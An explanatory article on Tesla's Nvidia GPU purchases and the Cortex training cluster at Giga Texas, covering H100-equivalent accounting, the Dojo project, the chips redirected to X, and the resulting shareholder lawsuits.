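# Tesla's Nvidia purchases and the Cortex training cluster

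## Tesla's training computers before Cortex, to early 2024

Tesla, the American carmaker run by Elon Musk, develops the software for its self-driving cars and its humanoid robot, Optimus, on tens of thousands of Nvidia processors. Most of them are in Cortex, a pair of data centres at Giga Texas, Tesla's factory and headquarters in Austin. Tesla has spent billions of dollars on this hardware, and Musk has repeatedly forecast in public how many chips would arrive and when. Tesla began buying Nvidia chips well before Cortex. It showed its first large Nvidia cluster in 2021 and reported having about 35,000 H100 chips in April 2024.

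### Why a carmaker needs a data centre

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses a neural network to turn images from eight cameras into a three-dimensional picture of lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and other cars. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers train the network by running it on recorded examples and adjusting the parameters until its output is right.

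The training examples come from customers' cars. Shapiro described the process as it worked in 2021 in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*. A network ran in the car in "shadow mode", making predictions without controlling anything. The system logged its mistakes, and engineers collected those cases into a training set. The network then trained on the set repeatedly in the data centre until it stopped making the mistakes, and Tesla sent the improved version back to the cars. The set then held about a million ten-second clips, or 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) of video.

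Labelling the clips also takes a lot of computing. At *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), a technical presentation and recruiting event, engineers described a network that lost track of a truck ahead after the truck dumped snow in front of the camera. Tesla collected similar clips from its fleet, and its servers labelled 10,000 of them within a week, a job that would have taken human labellers several months. Unlike the car, the servers can use later footage from a clip to work out where everything was. When Tesla stopped using radar, it repeated the process for 200 kinds of difficult conditions, which produced more than 10 billion labels and used thousands of processors.

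Running the finished network, called inference, happens mostly on a small Tesla-designed chip inside the car. *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (Patel and Kostovic, 2023) puts the 2023 version of that chip at about 122 trillion operations per second, with two chips per car. Those chips limit the size of the network, so Tesla trains small networks for an unusually long time to get the most out of them. Musk made a similar point on the company's January 2024 earnings call, saying that the more effort goes into training, the less the car needs at inference, much as an experienced driver needs less concentration than a beginner (Insider Monkey, *Tesla, Inc. (NASDAQ:TSLA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). Part of Tesla's demand for data-centre chips therefore comes from its choice of cheap hardware for the car.

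Tesla's "AI spending" figures combine training with inference in the cars. In June 2024 Musk wrote that about half of that year's roughly $10 billion of AI spending was internal, mostly the inference computers and sensors in the cars. He forecast that Tesla would spend $3 billion to $4 billion on Nvidia hardware, as Fortune (2024) reported. Reading the $10 billion as a chip order would therefore overstate the forecast Nvidia purchases by a factor of about three.

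### What an H100 equivalent is

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks as well as video games. The Nvidia data-centre GPUs relevant here are the A100, released in 2020, the H100, released in 2022, and the H200. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100 and has the same peak arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and faster. A training cluster links thousands of these GPUs through a fast network to train one neural network together.

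Companies that own a mixture of chips often state the total in "H100 equivalents". They multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's speed relative to an H100, and add the results. A chip has several speeds, so the total depends on which one is used.

A company's total in H100 equivalents depends on how the chips are compared. Suppose it owns 1,000 H100s and 1,000 A100s. By Nvidia's published peak figures, an A100 does about 312 trillion operations per second (312 teraflops) with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and an H100 does about 989. An A100 then counts as 0.32 of an H100, and the company owns about 1,320 H100 equivalents. But the H100 can also use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 can't, at twice the speed. Counting the H100 at that speed lowers the total to about 1,160. If the chips are compared by memory speed, which is often the real bottleneck,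 an A100 counts as 0.6 of an H100 and the total rises to about 1,610. An H200 counts as exactly one H100 on arithmetic and about 1.4 on memory speed.

None of these totals is wrong, but a figure in H100 equivalents is hard to interpret unless the company says which speed it used, and Tesla generally hasn't.

### The Nvidia clusters of 2021 to 2023

In June 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, briefly promoted a new cluster in a talk at a computer-vision conference. AIwire (2021) reported that week that it had 720 nodes with eight A100s each, or 5,760 in total. It was the company's third cluster, according to Data Center Dynamics (2021).

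Karpathy thought it was roughly the fifth most powerful supercomputer in the world. That is hard to check, because published speeds for the machine differ by a factor of more than 20. Shapiro gave 1.8 exaflops (1.8 million teraflops), while Data Center Dynamics gave up to 80 petaflops (80,000 teraflops). The larger figure is 5,760 times the A100's 16-bit peak. The smaller one resembles a result from Linpack, the standard test for supercomputer rankings, which uses slower, more precise 64-bit numbers. At AI Day, two months after Karpathy's talk, the engineer in charge of training infrastructure put Tesla's total at "barely shy of 10,000 GPUs".

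On August 12, 2022, Tim Zaman, an engineering manager at Tesla, posted that the company had upgraded the machine to 7,360 A100s, making it "Top-7 by gpu-count" (quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Now Has the 7th-Largest GPU Supercomputer in the World*, 2022). That was 1,600 more chips than in 2021, an increase of nearly 28 percent. In *Tesla Bulks Up Its GPU-Powered AI Super*, Trader (2022) noted that Tesla had never publicly benchmarked the system and estimated its performance at about 100 Linpack petaflops by scaling up the result of a similar Nvidia machine. Meta was finishing a cluster of 16,000 A100s that summer.

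By June 2023, Patel and Kostovic estimated that Tesla had a total of about 16,000 A100s and 4,000 V100s, the generation before the A100. They called this a very small amount compared with Microsoft and Meta, which each had more than 100,000 GPUs.

Tesla switched on its first big H100 cluster, with some 10,000 of the chips, in the last week of August 2023. Zaman confirmed the launch, as Wodecki (2023) reported in *Tesla Self-Driving Tech Powered by Nvidia AI Chips*. The cluster reportedly cost $300 million. *Elon Musk Unveils $300M Tesla Supercomputer With 10K Nvidia Chips* lists its speed as both 340 petaflops and nearly 40 exaflops. The lower figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, while the higher one assumes 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros in the network. Real training runs rarely get near the higher figure.

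It is less clear when the cluster started doing useful work. Musk said on the October 2023 earnings call that Tesla had recently completed it and still had to bring it into production, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Is Rapidly Developing AI with Best Real-World AI Team on Earth*. The August date is probably when the cluster was powered on. Its reported size is consistent with Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2023), filed with the US securities regulator on October 18, which describes training compute as "more than doubling compared to Q2". The older chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate by Patel and Kostovic are equivalent to about 5,500 H100s in 16-bit speed, so adding 10,000 H100s would nearly triple the total.

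### Dojo, and why Tesla kept buying from Nvidia

During this period Tesla was also designing its own training computer, Dojo. Musk had talked about it publicly since 2019, and in August 2020 he described it as a machine for processing vast amounts of video. Tesla officially announced it a year later at AI Day, where the project's leader, Ganesh Venkataramanan, said the aim was the best possible training performance at a lower cost and with less electricity.

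Venkataramanan argued that adding processors to a cluster is easy, but adding bandwidth between them is very difficult, and cutting the delay of each message is harder still. Processors in a large cluster therefore spend time waiting for data from one another. To reduce this waiting, Tesla designed the whole machine to resemble one continuous sheet of processors. Engineers made the basic core small enough for a signal to cross in one clock cycle, and packed it with wiring. They put 354 of these cores on a chip, the D1, and gave it only hardware for machine learning. D1s connect directly to their neighbours, and Tesla mounted 25 of them on a package the size of a silicon wafer. Software spreads a neural network over the sheet so that most messages travel only a short way.

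Tesla claimed in 2021 that Dojo would process vision data four times faster than existing systems, according to *Dances With Robots*, and planned to have a first cluster running the next year. The schedule slipped. Patel and Kostovic reported that Tesla was supposed to increase production several times in 2022 but never did, because of problems with the chip and the system around it. The package also had no memory directly attached, so Tesla had to make another chip to connect it to memory.

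Tesla's planned Dojo system of about 3,000 D1 chips would reach 1.1 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic by the company's own figures, less than the 1.8 exaflops of the A100 cluster it already had in 2021. Each D1 was a little faster than an A100 but had well under half the speed of Nvidia's newer H100. These peak figures don't measure communication between chips, which was Dojo's selling point, so any advantage over Nvidia's hardware had to come largely from that.

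On the July 2023 earnings call, Musk promised to take Nvidia's hardware "as fast as Nvidia will deliver it to us", and added that "if they could deliver us enough GPUs, we might not need Dojo" (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion to build a ‘Dojo’*). GPUs were scarce at the time, and *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023) described their supply as a possible bottleneck for the whole field. On this account, Tesla pursued Dojo in case Nvidia couldn't deliver enough GPUs, as well as to save money.

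Musk also said on that call that Tesla would spend well over $1 billion on Dojo through the following year, including research and development, and might reach 100 exaflops of training capacity by the end of 2024 from Dojo and Nvidia chips together. Data Center Dynamics noted that nobody had said which benchmark the 100 exaflops referred to, which greatly affects how many chips the target would require. Byrne, in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, converted the target into "more than 25,000" H100s, a figure that is correct only at the chip's highest 8-bit speed. At the ordinary 16-bit speed, the target would take about 100,000.

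By January 2024 Musk had considerably lowered expectations for Dojo. When an analyst on that month's earnings call pointed out that Tesla's results did not mention it, Musk answered that the company was "hedging our bets" with significant orders from Nvidia and that Dojo was "a long shot worth taking". (Tesla shut the project down in 2025 and restarted it in 2026.) The same week New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a $500 million Dojo installation at Tesla's plant in Buffalo. In a January 26 post printed by Electrek, Musk replied that the sum was "only equivalent to a 10k H100 system from Nvidia", that Tesla would spend more than that on Nvidia hardware during 2024, and that competing in AI took "at least several billion dollars per year". The $500 million covered five years, according to EV inFocus' *Tesla to invest in Dojo in NY state*, so at Musk's price it would buy an average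 of 2,000 H100s a year.

### The 35,000 H100s of April 2024

On the April 2024 earnings call, Musk said that Tesla had installed and commissioned roughly 35,000 H100s and expected about 85,000 by the end of the year. Data Center Dynamics noticed that the presentation for the same call used a different unit. Tesla's *Q1 2024 Update* (2024) charts training capacity in "H100 Equivalent GPUs" without explaining the conversion. Wccftech (2024) read the last point on that chart as nearly 40,000.

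The 35,000 figure could mean actual H100s or a mixture of chips with equivalent computing power. Tesla also reported that training compute had grown by more than 130 percent in the quarter and that it had spent $1.0 billion on AI infrastructure. If the total was 35,000 at the end of March, it was at most about 15,200 at the end of December, so Tesla had added about 20,000. At Musk's January price of $50,000 per H100, 20,000 chips would cost $1.0 billion. That match is closer than one would expect, since Tesla need not have paid for the chips in the same quarter it installed them, but it makes it likely that the growth was real and came mostly from new H100s.

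It is less clear what the starting 15,200 includes. It could be the 10,000 H100s of August 2023 plus the older A100s and V100s, which would add about 5,500 on the 16-bit measure. It could equally be H100s alone, since the research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla bought 15,000 of them in 2023, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk implies that Tesla's procuring AMD's Instinct MI300 for AI*. Musk's statement and the chart would also agree if Tesla had 35,000 physical H100s and the older chips brought the total to around 40,000. The count may include Dojo as well, since Musk used the same unit for it a few months later, forecasting the equivalent of 8,000 H100s by the end of 2024, as 3DTested's *Elon Musk reveals photos of Dojo D1 Supercomputer cluster* (2024) reported. Tesla has published nothing that would settle the question, but the plausible range for physical H100s is from somewhat under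 30,000 to 35,000.

Tesla also did not say where the chips were installed. The Cortex building in Austin was still under construction in June 2024, so most of the 35,000 were probably running somewhere else. Adding later counts of the GPUs in Cortex to this figure could count some chips twice, because Tesla may have moved some of them to Texas.

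## The Nvidia chips redirected from Tesla to X and xAI

In April 2024, Musk forecast that Tesla would have 85,000 H100s by the end of the year, which meant adding 50,000 in about eight months, or roughly 6,000 a month. Tesla had added around 20,000 in the first quarter, so it could meet the target by keeping up nearly the same pace. A few days after the earnings call, Musk wrote on X, his social network, that Tesla would spend about $10 billion in 2024 on training and inference combined.

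On June 4, six weeks after the call, CNBC's *Elon Musk ordered Nvidia to ship thousands of AI chips* cast doubt on both forecasts. According to the report, which was based on internal Nvidia correspondence, Musk had also told Nvidia to send X a large batch of H100s reserved for Tesla.

### What Nvidia's staff wrote

X is the former Twitter, which Musk bought for $44 billion in 2022. In 2023 he founded xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Both companies were private and closely connected. Musk had said that X's investors would own 25 percent of xAI, and xAI ran some of its training and inference in X's data centres.

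In December 2023, Nvidia staff wrote in a memo that Musk was putting X ahead of Tesla. A shipment of 12,000 H100s "originally slated for Tesla" would go to X, and Tesla would later get the 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June. The quoted lines name only X as the recipient. xAI is linked to the chips through its use of X's data centres, so headlines about chips going to xAI went slightly beyond the evidence.

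CNBC valued the delayed chips at more than $500 million, which works out to about $42,000 each. Musk's January figure of $50,000 was somewhat higher, but it was for a complete system.

The exchange delayed Tesla's supply of chips but didn't permanently reduce it. The length of the delay is unclear because the memo doesn't split the 12,000 replacements between January and June. Assuming Tesla would otherwise have switched the chips on in December, it lost about 1,000 chip-years (one month's use of 12,000 chips) if nearly all the replacements came in January, about 6,000 if nearly all came in June, and 3,500 if they were split evenly. It is also unclear whether the replacements arrived on time, which site the original chips were meant for, and whether anyone at Tesla other than Musk agreed to the swap.

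A February 2024 email described Musk's plan for xAI to build the world's largest GPU cluster in North Dakota, with some capacity by June. Nvidia staff described a "Musk mandate" to make 100,000 chips available to xAI by the end of the year. xAI later built its cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, instead. At the time of the email, Grok's model ran on rented Amazon and Oracle machines, with X providing extra capacity. The 100,000 chips were twice what Tesla needed to add to reach its own target, over much the same months and from the same supplier, though the email does not show Musk taking more chips from Tesla.

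In an email from late April, just after Musk made his forecasts, Nvidia staff wrote that his comment on the earnings call "conflicts with bookings" (the orders customers had placed). They wrote that his $10 billion post conflicted with both bookings and Nvidia's forecasts for its 2025 fiscal year. They also warned that Tesla's layoffs could further delay an "H100 project" at the Texas factory. CNBC concluded that Musk had given shareholders an exaggerated picture of Tesla's purchases.

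Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters' *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla* (2024) quoted the December memo the same day but took the wording from CNBC, so the details of the emails depend on CNBC's reading alone. The swap itself is better established because Musk responded by explaining it.

### Musk's explanation and his $10 billion breakdown

Musk replied the same day in a post on X, quoted by The Decoder. "Tesla had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on", he wrote, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He said the southern extension of Giga Texas was almost complete and would house 50,000 H100s for training FSD. Tesla needed that many to get from 35,000 to its year-end target of 85,000, so unless it found room elsewhere, the target depended on one unfinished building. The project Nvidia's staff had worried about in April was also at the Texas factory.

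Musk also said that about half of the $10 billion was for internal spending and $3 billion to $4 billion was for Nvidia hardware. He put Nvidia hardware at roughly two-thirds of the cost of a training cluster. These figures are consistent. Two-thirds of the remaining $5 billion is $3.3 billion, and if Tesla bought 50,000 more H100s on top of the first quarter's 20,000 or so, the total would cost $2.9 billion at CNBC's implied price and $3.5 billion at Musk's.

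This breakdown explains part of the discrepancy described in the April email. Nvidia's order book could not have matched the $10 billion figure because half of it was for Tesla's own hardware, and Musk's April post had already said that the inference spending was mostly in the cars. The conflict between Nvidia's bookings and Musk's target of 85,000 H100s is harder to explain. Tesla could still have placed more orders after April, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that customers were "consuming every GPU that's out there", so late orders were risky. CNBC did not publish the number of chips Tesla had booked, so the size of the gap is unknown. The email shows at most that Tesla had not yet ordered everything Musk's target required by late April.

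### Did the swap hurt Tesla?

The dates support Musk's explanation, at least for Texas. If the extension was still "almost complete" in June 2024, it could not have housed 12,000 GPUs in December 2023. Even replacements delivered in June might have arrived before the building was ready.

But Tesla also ran Nvidia chips outside Texas. Its training capacity more than doubled in the first quarter of 2024, immediately after the memo, growing by the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, so there was room for a lot of new hardware. Other deliveries may have already claimed all of that space, in which case Musk was right and the 12,000 would have sat idle. Some of the 20,000 may have been X's January chips, in which case Tesla had the room but the delay for those chips was only a few weeks. Or Tesla may have had empty space in December that the redirected chips could have filled. The public evidence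 doesn't show which of these happened.

Nvidia's allocation policy doesn't settle the question either. On a February 2024 earnings call, Huang said that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly, and asked, "why allocate something when the data center's not ready?" Musk's explanation sounds like an application of that policy. But if Nvidia was already following it when it reserved the 12,000 chips for Tesla, its staff presumably expected Tesla to be ready. Tesla's plans may have slipped after that. The memo also attributes the change to Musk's priorities and doesn't mention Nvidia checking Tesla's buildings. And a policy of not supplying unready customers doesn't explain why X got the chips when so many other companies were waiting.

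Tesla had at most about 15,200 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, so 12,000 more H100s would have increased its computing power by almost 80 percent. A former Tesla supply-chain analyst told CNBC that redirecting such a large shipment was extreme given the shortage, and that Tesla had given up time it could have used to build its cluster in Texas or New York. But if Tesla really had no room for the chips, taking delivery would have cost it money. Assuming a useful life of five years, $500 million of chips lose about $50 million in value in six months, even if they sit unused.

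A place near the front of Nvidia's queue was also valuable. X got its chips earlier and Tesla got the same number later, with no reported payment for the difference. That trade was fair only if Tesla couldn't have used the chips earlier. Musk's explanation is probably true of the Texas building but unproven for Tesla as a whole. The most likely harm to Tesla is a delay of some months to part of one order.

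Tesla's lack of space for the chips can justify sending a shipment elsewhere, but it isn't much of a defence of how the company planned its data centres. Musk was responsible for Tesla's construction schedule as well as its chip orders.

### Should Musk have made the decision?

Musk may have been the wrong person to approve the swap, even if it did Tesla no harm. As a Tesla director and officer, he had a fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but he also controlled X, which wanted the same scarce chips. Joel Fleming, a lawyer who often represents investors in disputes with public companies, told CNBC that a person in this position may end up channelling an opportunity from one company to the other. Fleming thinks executives without a conflict should make such decisions instead.

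Musk's public reply addressed only whether the redirection had harmed Tesla. He explained why Tesla had no use for the chips in December, but did not say who had decided that or whether anyone had acted solely on Tesla's behalf.

There is a reasonable case for Musk's decision. Chief executives routinely change delivery dates without asking the board, and a swap that puts idle chips to use can benefit both companies. Running both companies probably also let Musk arrange it faster. Still, an independent check would have taken little effort. Tesla's finance chief or a couple of outside directors could have confirmed that Tesla had no room for the chips and asked X for something in return for going first. If Musk's account is accurate, they would presumably have approved the swap, and he would have had a much better answer in June.

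The two issues are separate, but a lawsuit can connect them. Under Delaware law, which governed Tesla at the time, a judge can require someone on both sides of a deal to prove that it was fair, unless independent directors or shareholders approved it. Evidence that the chips would otherwise have sat in a warehouse would then help Musk, but he might have to provide it himself.

Tesla also didn't tell investors about the swap. Automotive Dive noted that Musk didn't mention it on the April call, when he told them how quickly the company's stock of H100s would grow. The delayed chips were worth half the $1.0 billion Tesla spent on AI infrastructure in the first quarter.

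### The demand for 25 percent of the votes

Shareholders had a particular reason to be suspicious. In January 2024, a few weeks after the memo, Musk posted that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes. He wanted enough to be influential, but not so much that other shareholders couldn't overturn him. Otherwise he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. Tesla's latest filing at the time of CNBC's report put his holding at 20.5 percent, and that included options from a 2018 pay package which a Delaware court had ordered Tesla to cancel. (Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.)

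Musk presented this as a concern about control, saying he didn't want to develop powerful technology at a company that might later remove him. On that reading, the post was a candid warning, and shareholders could decide whether to give him the votes. Ross Gerber, an investor and longtime Tesla supporter, called it "blackmail". Critics like Gerber thought Musk already had a duty to develop Tesla's business and was asking for a reward for doing so. To them, the chip swap looked like proof that he would carry out the threat. The Decoder also linked the redirected chips to the 25 percent demand.

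The timing fits that theory only loosely. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, ten months before the demand, and redirected the chips before making it in public. He also arranged for Tesla to get 12,000 chips back, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to deprive the company of hardware. A simpler explanation is that X needed the chips sooner and Musk regarded both orders as his to rearrange. The former supply-chain analyst similarly described him as someone who treats his companies as extensions of himself. Musk had already brought in dozens of Tesla's Autopilot engineers to help at Twitter after he bought it, and at least five former Tesla employees had joined xAI.

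Musk's demand for voting power makes the conflict of interest more serious. He had told shareholders that where he built AI products depended on it, so they had less reason to trust that he would divide scarce hardware based only on Tesla's needs.

### Senator Warren's letter and the lawsuits

In August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Tesla's board about Musk's conflicts of interest, quoting the December memo from CNBC's report. She had raised concerns with the board's chair, Robyn Denholm, in December 2022, soon after Musk bought Twitter. The new letter also cited reporting that X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, didn't have the final say there because of Musk's involvement. If so, Musk was on both sides of the swap, possibly with no independent decision-maker on either. Warren's letter couldn't compel the board to act, and the courts were a more serious threat.

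On June 13, 2024, nine days after CNBC's report, the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They filed a derivative suit, meaning that they sued on Tesla's behalf and any damages would normally go to the company. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), the shareholders alleged that Musk breached his duties by founding and running xAI, hiring Tesla employees for it, diverting microchips from Tesla to X and xAI, and using Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. They accused the directors of failing to supervise him. Rhode Island's public pension fund had sued three days earlier, alleging among other things that xAI was a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla.

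Later on the day the Cleveland Bakers suit was filed, holders of 63 percent of Tesla's shares voted to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas. They also adopted a bylaw requiring shareholders to bring derivative suits in Texas. Tesla asked the Delaware court to apply that bylaw to the suits already pending there.

Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who had twice rejected Musk's pay package, gave up several Musk cases, including this one, in March 2026 after his lawyers accused her of bias over a LinkedIn post. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Cases in Delaware to Be Reassigned After Bias Alleged* (2026) reported that McCormick denied supporting the post. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David took over on April 4 and dismissed the suits nine days later.

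David held that enforcing the shareholders' choice of Texas was not unfair, because Tesla had announced the bylaw in April 2024, before anyone sued, and it took effect before the defendants appeared in court. David made no finding on whether Musk had breached his duties, so the dismissal is not evidence for or against the swap.

The shareholders can still sue in Texas, and Tesla has conceded that Delaware law would govern the merits of claims about events before the move. Texas procedure could be a bigger obstacle, because the state now lets companies restrict derivative suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). On May 13, 2026, the shareholders asked Delaware's Supreme Court to revive the cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). The appeal is about where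 the cases should be heard, so the allegations about the chips would remain undecided even if the shareholders won.

### Tesla's stake in xAI and then SpaceX

In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, the company its shareholders were suing over. Tesla executives argued that the deal would save Tesla from spending similar resources on AI itself, and Musk said many investors had asked for it, Fortune (2026) reported. The lawsuits have not resolved whether xAI was an opportunity that belonged to Tesla. If it was, Tesla agreed to pay $2 billion for part of a business it should have owned from the start. If it wasn't, Tesla was investing in a related company, though again with Musk on both sides of the deal.

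Tesla never received the xAI shares. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, completed its takeover of xAI on February 2, which turned Tesla's right to buy xAI stock into a right to buy SpaceX stock. SpaceX issued Tesla 3.8 million shares on March 12, after a regulatory waiting period, according to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026). By May 1, a stock split had turned them into 18,990,195 shares, for which Tesla had paid about $105 each.

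The investment has made money on paper. Quartz (2026) reported that Tesla recorded an unrealised gain of $1.005 billion on the shares in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as its net income of $1.11 billion. Tesla then recorded an unrealised loss of $142 million in the third quarter, according to Rockweew's *Tesla perde US$ 142 milhões com ações da SpaceX no Q3 2026* (2026). If Tesla kept all the shares and booked no earlier gain or loss, its $2 billion stake was worth about $2.9 billion at the end of September. That gain doesn't resolve the complaint about the 12,000 H100s, because Tesla paid for the stake and the chips went to X more than two years earlier.

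On October 20, 2026, Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX had each set up a special committee to discuss a possible merger, but cautioned that many hurdles remained, according to *Tesla's Q3 profit drops as it prepares for possible merger* (Condon, 2026). Such committees normally consist of directors with no personal interest in the deal, so that someone other than Musk can negotiate for Tesla.

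## Building the first Cortex cluster, mid-2024 to the end of 2025

In June 2024, Tesla's target of 85,000 H100s by the end of the year depended on an unfinished building, the southern extension of Giga Texas. Tesla started moving servers into it in July and had about 50,000 H100s running there by the end of December. By September 2025 it had expanded the cluster, by then known as Cortex, to the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

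### The building, its cooling and its power supply

Tesla's *Q2 2024 Update* (2024) describes the extension as nearly complete and as the future home of the company's largest H100 cluster. Data Center Dynamics reported that Musk said on that quarter's earnings call that work on the building had been going on "24/7" and that the first racks were moving in. The outlet also wrote that the project was reportedly behind schedule and that Musk had fired the construction manager in April.

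Tesla cools Cortex with water, which carries heat away from tightly packed processors much better than air does. The water must then release that heat outdoors, which is presumably why the roof has enormous fans. Kothari (2024), in *Tesla's 'Cortex' Supercomputer Is What Its Robotaxi Hopes Ride On*, compared them to aircraft propellers.

Musk said in June 2024 that the site would have 130 megawatts of power and cooling that year and 500 megawatts within 18 months, according to 42HOW's *Tesla's March Towards AI Beyond Its Auto Business* (2024). The first figure can be compared with an estimate for 50,000 H100s. The GPUs are installed in servers of eight, and Nvidia rates its version of that server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, including processors, memory and fans. Tesla would need 6,250 servers, which would use up to 64 megawatts, 35 of them for the GPUs at 700 watts each. Adding 10 percent for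 the network and storage, and another 25 percent for cooling and electrical losses, gives about 88 megawatts.

So 130 megawatts was enough for the first 50,000 chips and roughly 24,000 more. By the same estimate, 500 megawatts would run about 285,000 H100s, far more than Tesla had publicly said it would install in the extension. Musk's 18-month schedule for the expansion to 500 megawatts ended in December 2025. The 81,000 H100 equivalents in Cortex that September would need about 140 megawatts, so the expansion was well behind schedule unless Tesla had built a lot of power capacity it wasn't using.

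### The conflicting chip counts of August 2024

Several figures for the cluster's size were already circulating when Musk published a video of it on August 26, 2024. The initial plan was for 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, followed by 20,000 of Tesla's own processors. Musk now said Cortex had about 100,000 H100s and H200s, which Kothari reported as "more than 100,000".

These figures are compatible if they describe different stages. Tesla had promised 50,000 Nvidia chips for 2024, while 100,000 was the size the cluster would eventually reach, with no firm date. Tesla didn't have 100,000 GPUs running in Texas that August, since it reported only 29,000 two months later. The 20,000 Tesla processors are harder to trace, because Tesla didn't mention installing them in any quarterly update for the rest of 2024 or the first three quarters of 2025.

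42HOW added to the confusion in July by reporting that Tesla had 35,000 H100s and would add 90,000 by the end of the year, for a total of 125,000. 42HOW probably misread Tesla's chart of planned capacity, whose scale stopped at 90,000 for the whole company.

Some outlets also wrongly attributed Cortex to X, and Kothari mistakenly listed xAI's Memphis cluster among Tesla's supercomputers. Anyone adding up Tesla's chips from that month's coverage could easily be off by a factor of two.

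### What Tesla installed, and when

In October 2024 Tesla reported that it was training "ahead of schedule" on 29,000 H100s in Texas and expected to have 50,000 by the end of the month. Tesla hasn't published that schedule, which had probably been revised, given the trouble with the building.

Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2024 Update* (2025) reports that the company completed a cluster of roughly 50,000 H100s in the fourth quarter but gives no exact date. Tesla may have finished by the end of October as planned or up to two months later, so filling the building took between three and six months.

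Growth slowed in 2025. Tesla's *Q1 2025 Update* (2025) gives no figure for Cortex. In July Tesla reported adding 16,000 H200s, for a total of 67,000 H100 equivalents. In October it put the total at 81,000 but didn't identify the chips that made up the additional 14,000. Cortex had grown by about 31,000 H100 equivalents in nine months, compared with 50,000 actual H100s in the second half of 2024.

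The July figure also helps show how Tesla converts its chips to H100 equivalents. Adding 16,000 H200s to about 50,000 H100s gives 67,000 only if each H200 counts as roughly one H100, as it does when the chips are compared by arithmetic speed. Comparing them by memory speed would have given about 72,000.

Cortex eventually reached the size Musk had described. Tesla's presentation for the first quarter of 2026 lists it at more than 100,000 H100 equivalents, according to Converge Digest. The presentation came over a year and a half after the video.

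### Did Tesla reach 85,000 H100s in 2024?

Musk's target of 85,000 chips was for the whole company. Cortex had about 50,000 H100s, and Tesla had already reported 35,000 before it opened the building. Whether Tesla met the target depends on whether those older chips were still running elsewhere at the end of 2024 or Tesla had moved some of them into Cortex.

Tesla never said how many of the 29,000 H100s were new and how many came from its other sites. It also dropped the chart of total training capacity, which would have shown the answer, from its fourth-quarter update. Some indirect evidence comes from Tesla's report that its training compute grew by more than 75 percent in the third quarter of 2024. If it started the quarter with 35,000 to 40,000 H100 equivalents, about what it had in March, adding 29,000 new H100s would have increased its compute by 73 to 83 percent. The increase would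 have been much smaller if many of them had come from other Tesla sites.

Tesla reported that its computing power grew by more than 400 percent in 2024, which means it ended the year with over five times what it had at the start. It probably started with about 15,000 to 17,000 H100 equivalents, depending on whether the March total was 35,000 or nearly 40,000. Five times that is roughly 76,000 to 87,000, which Tesla couldn't have reached with Cortex alone.

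42HOW's *Tesla's AI Advancements* (2025) provides a third check. It put the whole company's capacity at 120,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025. Subtracting the 81,000 in Cortex leaves 39,000, almost exactly what Tesla had before Cortex opened. The match could be a coincidence, since Tesla may have retired old chips and bought new ones for other sites, but the simplest explanation is that the older clusters were still running.

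Tesla therefore probably ended 2024 with 85,000 to 90,000 H100 equivalents and met the target. Whether it had 85,000 physical H100s is less certain, because the original 35,000 may have included some older A100s and other chips. In that case the total could have been closer to 80,000, just short of the target. These figures rely on Tesla's own reporting, as nobody outside the company has counted the chips.

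This also limits how much redirecting the shipment of 12,000 H100s could have hurt Tesla. Tesla may have lost some months of computing, but it still got to roughly where Musk had said it would be by the end of the year.

### What Cortex trains

Tesla uses Cortex to train both FSD and Optimus, but hasn't published how it divides the computing time between them. Musk said in January 2025 that Optimus would probably need at least ten times as much training as the car before it could do a full range of useful jobs, Data Center Dynamics reported.

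Tesla has credited Cortex by name for only one version of FSD, V13, released in the fourth quarter of 2024. The company wrote that Cortex "helped enable" V13 and listed several improvements: 4.2 times as much training data, higher-resolution video, half the delay between a camera receiving light and the car responding, and a redesigned controller. Training on more data and sharper video takes more computing power. The shorter delay and the new controller depend mostly on engineering the software in the car, so a larger cluster explains them less well.

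Tesla also attributed the improved safety and comfort of FSD 12.5 partly to "increased data and training compute" and a fivefold increase in parameters. But drivers were already using that version in August 2024, when Tesla was still filling the new building, so Tesla probably did most of the training on its older clusters. Tesla made no specific claim about Cortex for V14, which it began releasing in October 2025.

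More computing plausibly made FSD better. Larger networks trained on more data have generally performed better across machine learning, and V13's higher-resolution video would have been slow to train on without a bigger cluster. But Tesla changed the data, the network and the rest of the software at the same time, and it hasn't published a test that separates their effects. A useful test would be to train the same network with different amounts of computing and compare how often drivers had to intervene on the same roads.

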